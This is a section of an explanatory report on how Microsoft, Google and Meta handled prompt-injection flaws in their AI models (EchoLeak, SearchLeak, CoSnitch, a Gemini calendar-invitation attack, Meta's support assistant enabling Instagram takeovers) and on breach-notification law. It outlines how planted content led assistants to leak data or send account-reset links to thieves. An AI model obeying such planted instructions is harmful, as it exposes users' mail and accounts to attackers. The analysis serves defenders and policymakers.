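A small test in which an attacker keeps trying to get around a patch can be better evidence that the patch works than a larger test with a fixed list of attacks. Developers have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the model, and should check for new faults as well as the old one. For example, SecAlign's training against injected commands came with a sharp rise in replies that users had not requested.

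### Did Microsoft and Google fix causes or instances?

A patch may stop the reported attack without fixing its cause. The later attacks on Copilot and Gemini give some indication of whether the vendors had fixed the cause.

Microsoft's clearest failure was in handling trusted servers that pass data on. EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through a Teams service that fetched outside addresses, and a year later SearchLeak used Bing in the same way. After EchoLeak, Microsoft could have checked every domain that Copilot's pages were allowed to contact and removed any that fetched addresses at anyone's request. Either it did not do this for the search page or it missed Bing's image search.

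The evidence from attacks that began with a link is more ambiguous. Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, a month after Varonis reported CoSnitch, which also used a link to attack the consumer product. CoSnitch stayed unpatched until August, so the January patch apparently did not cover every way for a link to put an attacker's words into Copilot. However, the two attacks may have used different code, and Varonis was looking hard for more flaws of this type. Successful patches also attract less attention because nobody publishes the attacks they prevented.

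Google's new defences blocked both the text in the researchers' calendar invitations and the underlying trick of waiting for a polite reply. But Google had not fixed the broader problem that an attacker could influence what the user's "yes" seemed to approve. The remedy it announced, 89 days after SafeBreach's report, was a better classifier. If the software still interprets a "yes" as it did before, an attacker who gets past the classifier could use the same trick.

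Some recurrence is unavoidable because nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore planted instructions. Repeating a mistake in ordinary code is less excusable, because engineers who find one can search the company's other products for the same mistake, a practice called variant analysis. A thorough search after EchoLeak should have found a flaw like SearchLeak.

### Meta's response to the Instagram takeovers

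Fixing the recovery tool would not have removed thieves who were already logged in to stolen accounts. Meta therefore put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint that required authentication before anyone could use the account. It also told owners to reset their passwords through verified channels.

In its letter to Nebraska, Meta promised to review "similar account recovery flows" across its platforms. Whittaker describes this as a check of Meta's other chatbots, but a review of recovery flows should include web forms that use no AI, and it could leave out an assistant with dangerous powers unrelated to recovery. The letter does not commit Meta to publishing the results.

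Meta spokesman Andy Stone told TechCrunch that the company had secured the affected accounts on Monday 1 June and then begun notifying people, according to The Next Web. The emails said Meta had "detected some suspicious activity that suggests your Instagram may have been compromised". They also told recipients not to worry and to reset their passwords, according to Business Today's *Instagram sends urgent warnings to users after Meta AI hack attempts* (2026).

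The published passages from these emails mention neither the support assistant nor a mistake by Meta, so a recipient could have concluded that their own password had been too weak. An unexpected request to reset a password also looks like phishing, and many of the recipients had probably just received reset messages that the attackers had triggered.

Meta's formal notice came later, on 19 June, according to its filing with the Maine Attorney General. That was 19 days after Meta discovered the flaw and 63 days after the first takeovers. Whittaker's report on 6 June that Meta was already notifying people probably refers to the earlier warnings. Meta offered no identity-theft protection, according to the same filing.

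Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms* reports complaints that there was no effective way to take a case to a human. One victim quoted by CPO Magazine spent six hours trying, and in that time Meta's support AI supplied four broken links in a row. These complaints do not show how common the problem was, but they show why a company that replaces support staff with an assistant needs another way to help people, especially victims of a flaw in the assistant, when it has to switch the assistant off.

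### When the law requires a notice

American companies notify people of data breaches mainly under state laws, because no federal law covers all breaches. The state laws typically apply when an outsider has acquired certain kinds of personal data, such as a name with a bank account number. Many also cover a username with its password. Companies have to tell the affected residents and often the state's attorney general.

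Account takeovers do not fit these categories neatly. Krebs on Security relayed a report that nobody had broken into Meta's back-end databases, yet the attackers could read private messages. On the Maine form, Meta described the breach only as "Other" and left the list of information acquired blank. Companies have 30 days to notify Maine residents after learning of a breach and its scope, so the 19 June notice was on time. Meta also notified Vermont's attorney general on 5 June, according to ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026).

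The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours after it becomes aware of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people (LexBlog, 2025). If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay. If the Instagram attackers took over European accounts, which seems likely if Meta's total is worldwide, the 72 hours ended on 3 June. Such reports are not normally public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta made one.

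In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only of breaches likely to cause a high risk. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* describes the proposal as awaiting a European Parliament committee decision, with the latest amendments dated 27 July 2026. The full Parliament and the member states would still have to agree after that, so the 72-hour rule is very probably still in force in December 2026.

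A newer EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the flaw itself, whether or not anyone's personal data is involved. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms, more than a year before most of its other rules. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. It must also report severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the timetable:

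1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

These reports go to a national computer-security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must separately inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

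Whether the Act covers an assistant depends partly on how people access it. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act covers an app installed on a phone but generally not a service used only through a web browser. Most large assistants are available in both forms. If the installed app depends on the assistant's servers, the Act probably covers a flaw on those servers too, because its definition of a product includes "remote data processing solutions".

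The Act would not have required Meta to report the Instagram flaw. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that manufacturers need not report exploitation they knew about before the duty began, and Meta had known since 31 May. For a flaw discovered now, the reporting deadline can run from a customer's complaint or a news story, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

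| Event | US state laws | GDPR | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 Instagram takeovers | Meta notified several states | Report probably due if European accounts were affected | No report, because Meta knew before 11 September |
| Criminals use an installed assistant to steal mail in December 2026 | Depends on the state and the data | Report due unless harm is unlikely | Report due once the evidence is reliable |
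| A researcher demonstrates the same theft on a test account, and nobody is known to have used it | None | None | None required |

The last row describes most of the assistant flaws that researchers have published. TechTarget notes that the Act's duty excludes vulnerabilities patched before anyone exploits them. ENISA says companies may voluntarily report such flaws and near misses. For example, nobody is known to have used CoSnitch, so Microsoft had no duty under these laws to tell users about it.

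A public warning before a fix would also alert attackers, which is a good reason not to require one. That reason largely disappears once the fix is in place. A notice could then tell users which connected services were at risk and when, so that they could check for messages sent from their accounts without their knowledge or change a password stored in their mail.

The legal deadlines also depend on what the company can detect. An injected request may look like ordinary use, so a company with poor logs may never become aware of a theft and never have to report it. Better logs would reveal more thefts, but companies would have to protect them, because a full record of an assistant's work can contain the same private mail as the account.

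### Lawsuits and regulators

No lawsuit or regulator's action over the 2026 takeovers appears to have become public by early December 2026. In an earlier case over hacked accounts, a *Class Action Complaint* (2024) filed in a US federal court alleges that Meta broke its promises by doing nothing for hacked users after it "decimated" its customer support team in layoffs. It cites a letter in which state attorneys general reported that complaints about account takeovers rose by 270% to 740% in one year.

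In April 2026, in what appears to be the same case, Meta asked the judge to dismiss the plaintiffs' third amended complaint. It argued that its terms do not guarantee access to an account, according to MLex's *Meta moves to dismiss third amended complaint in class action* (2026). If the court agrees, Instagram's victims could find it harder to sue over the lack of help after the thefts. They might still have a different claim, because Meta's own system sent the reset links for their accounts to the thieves.
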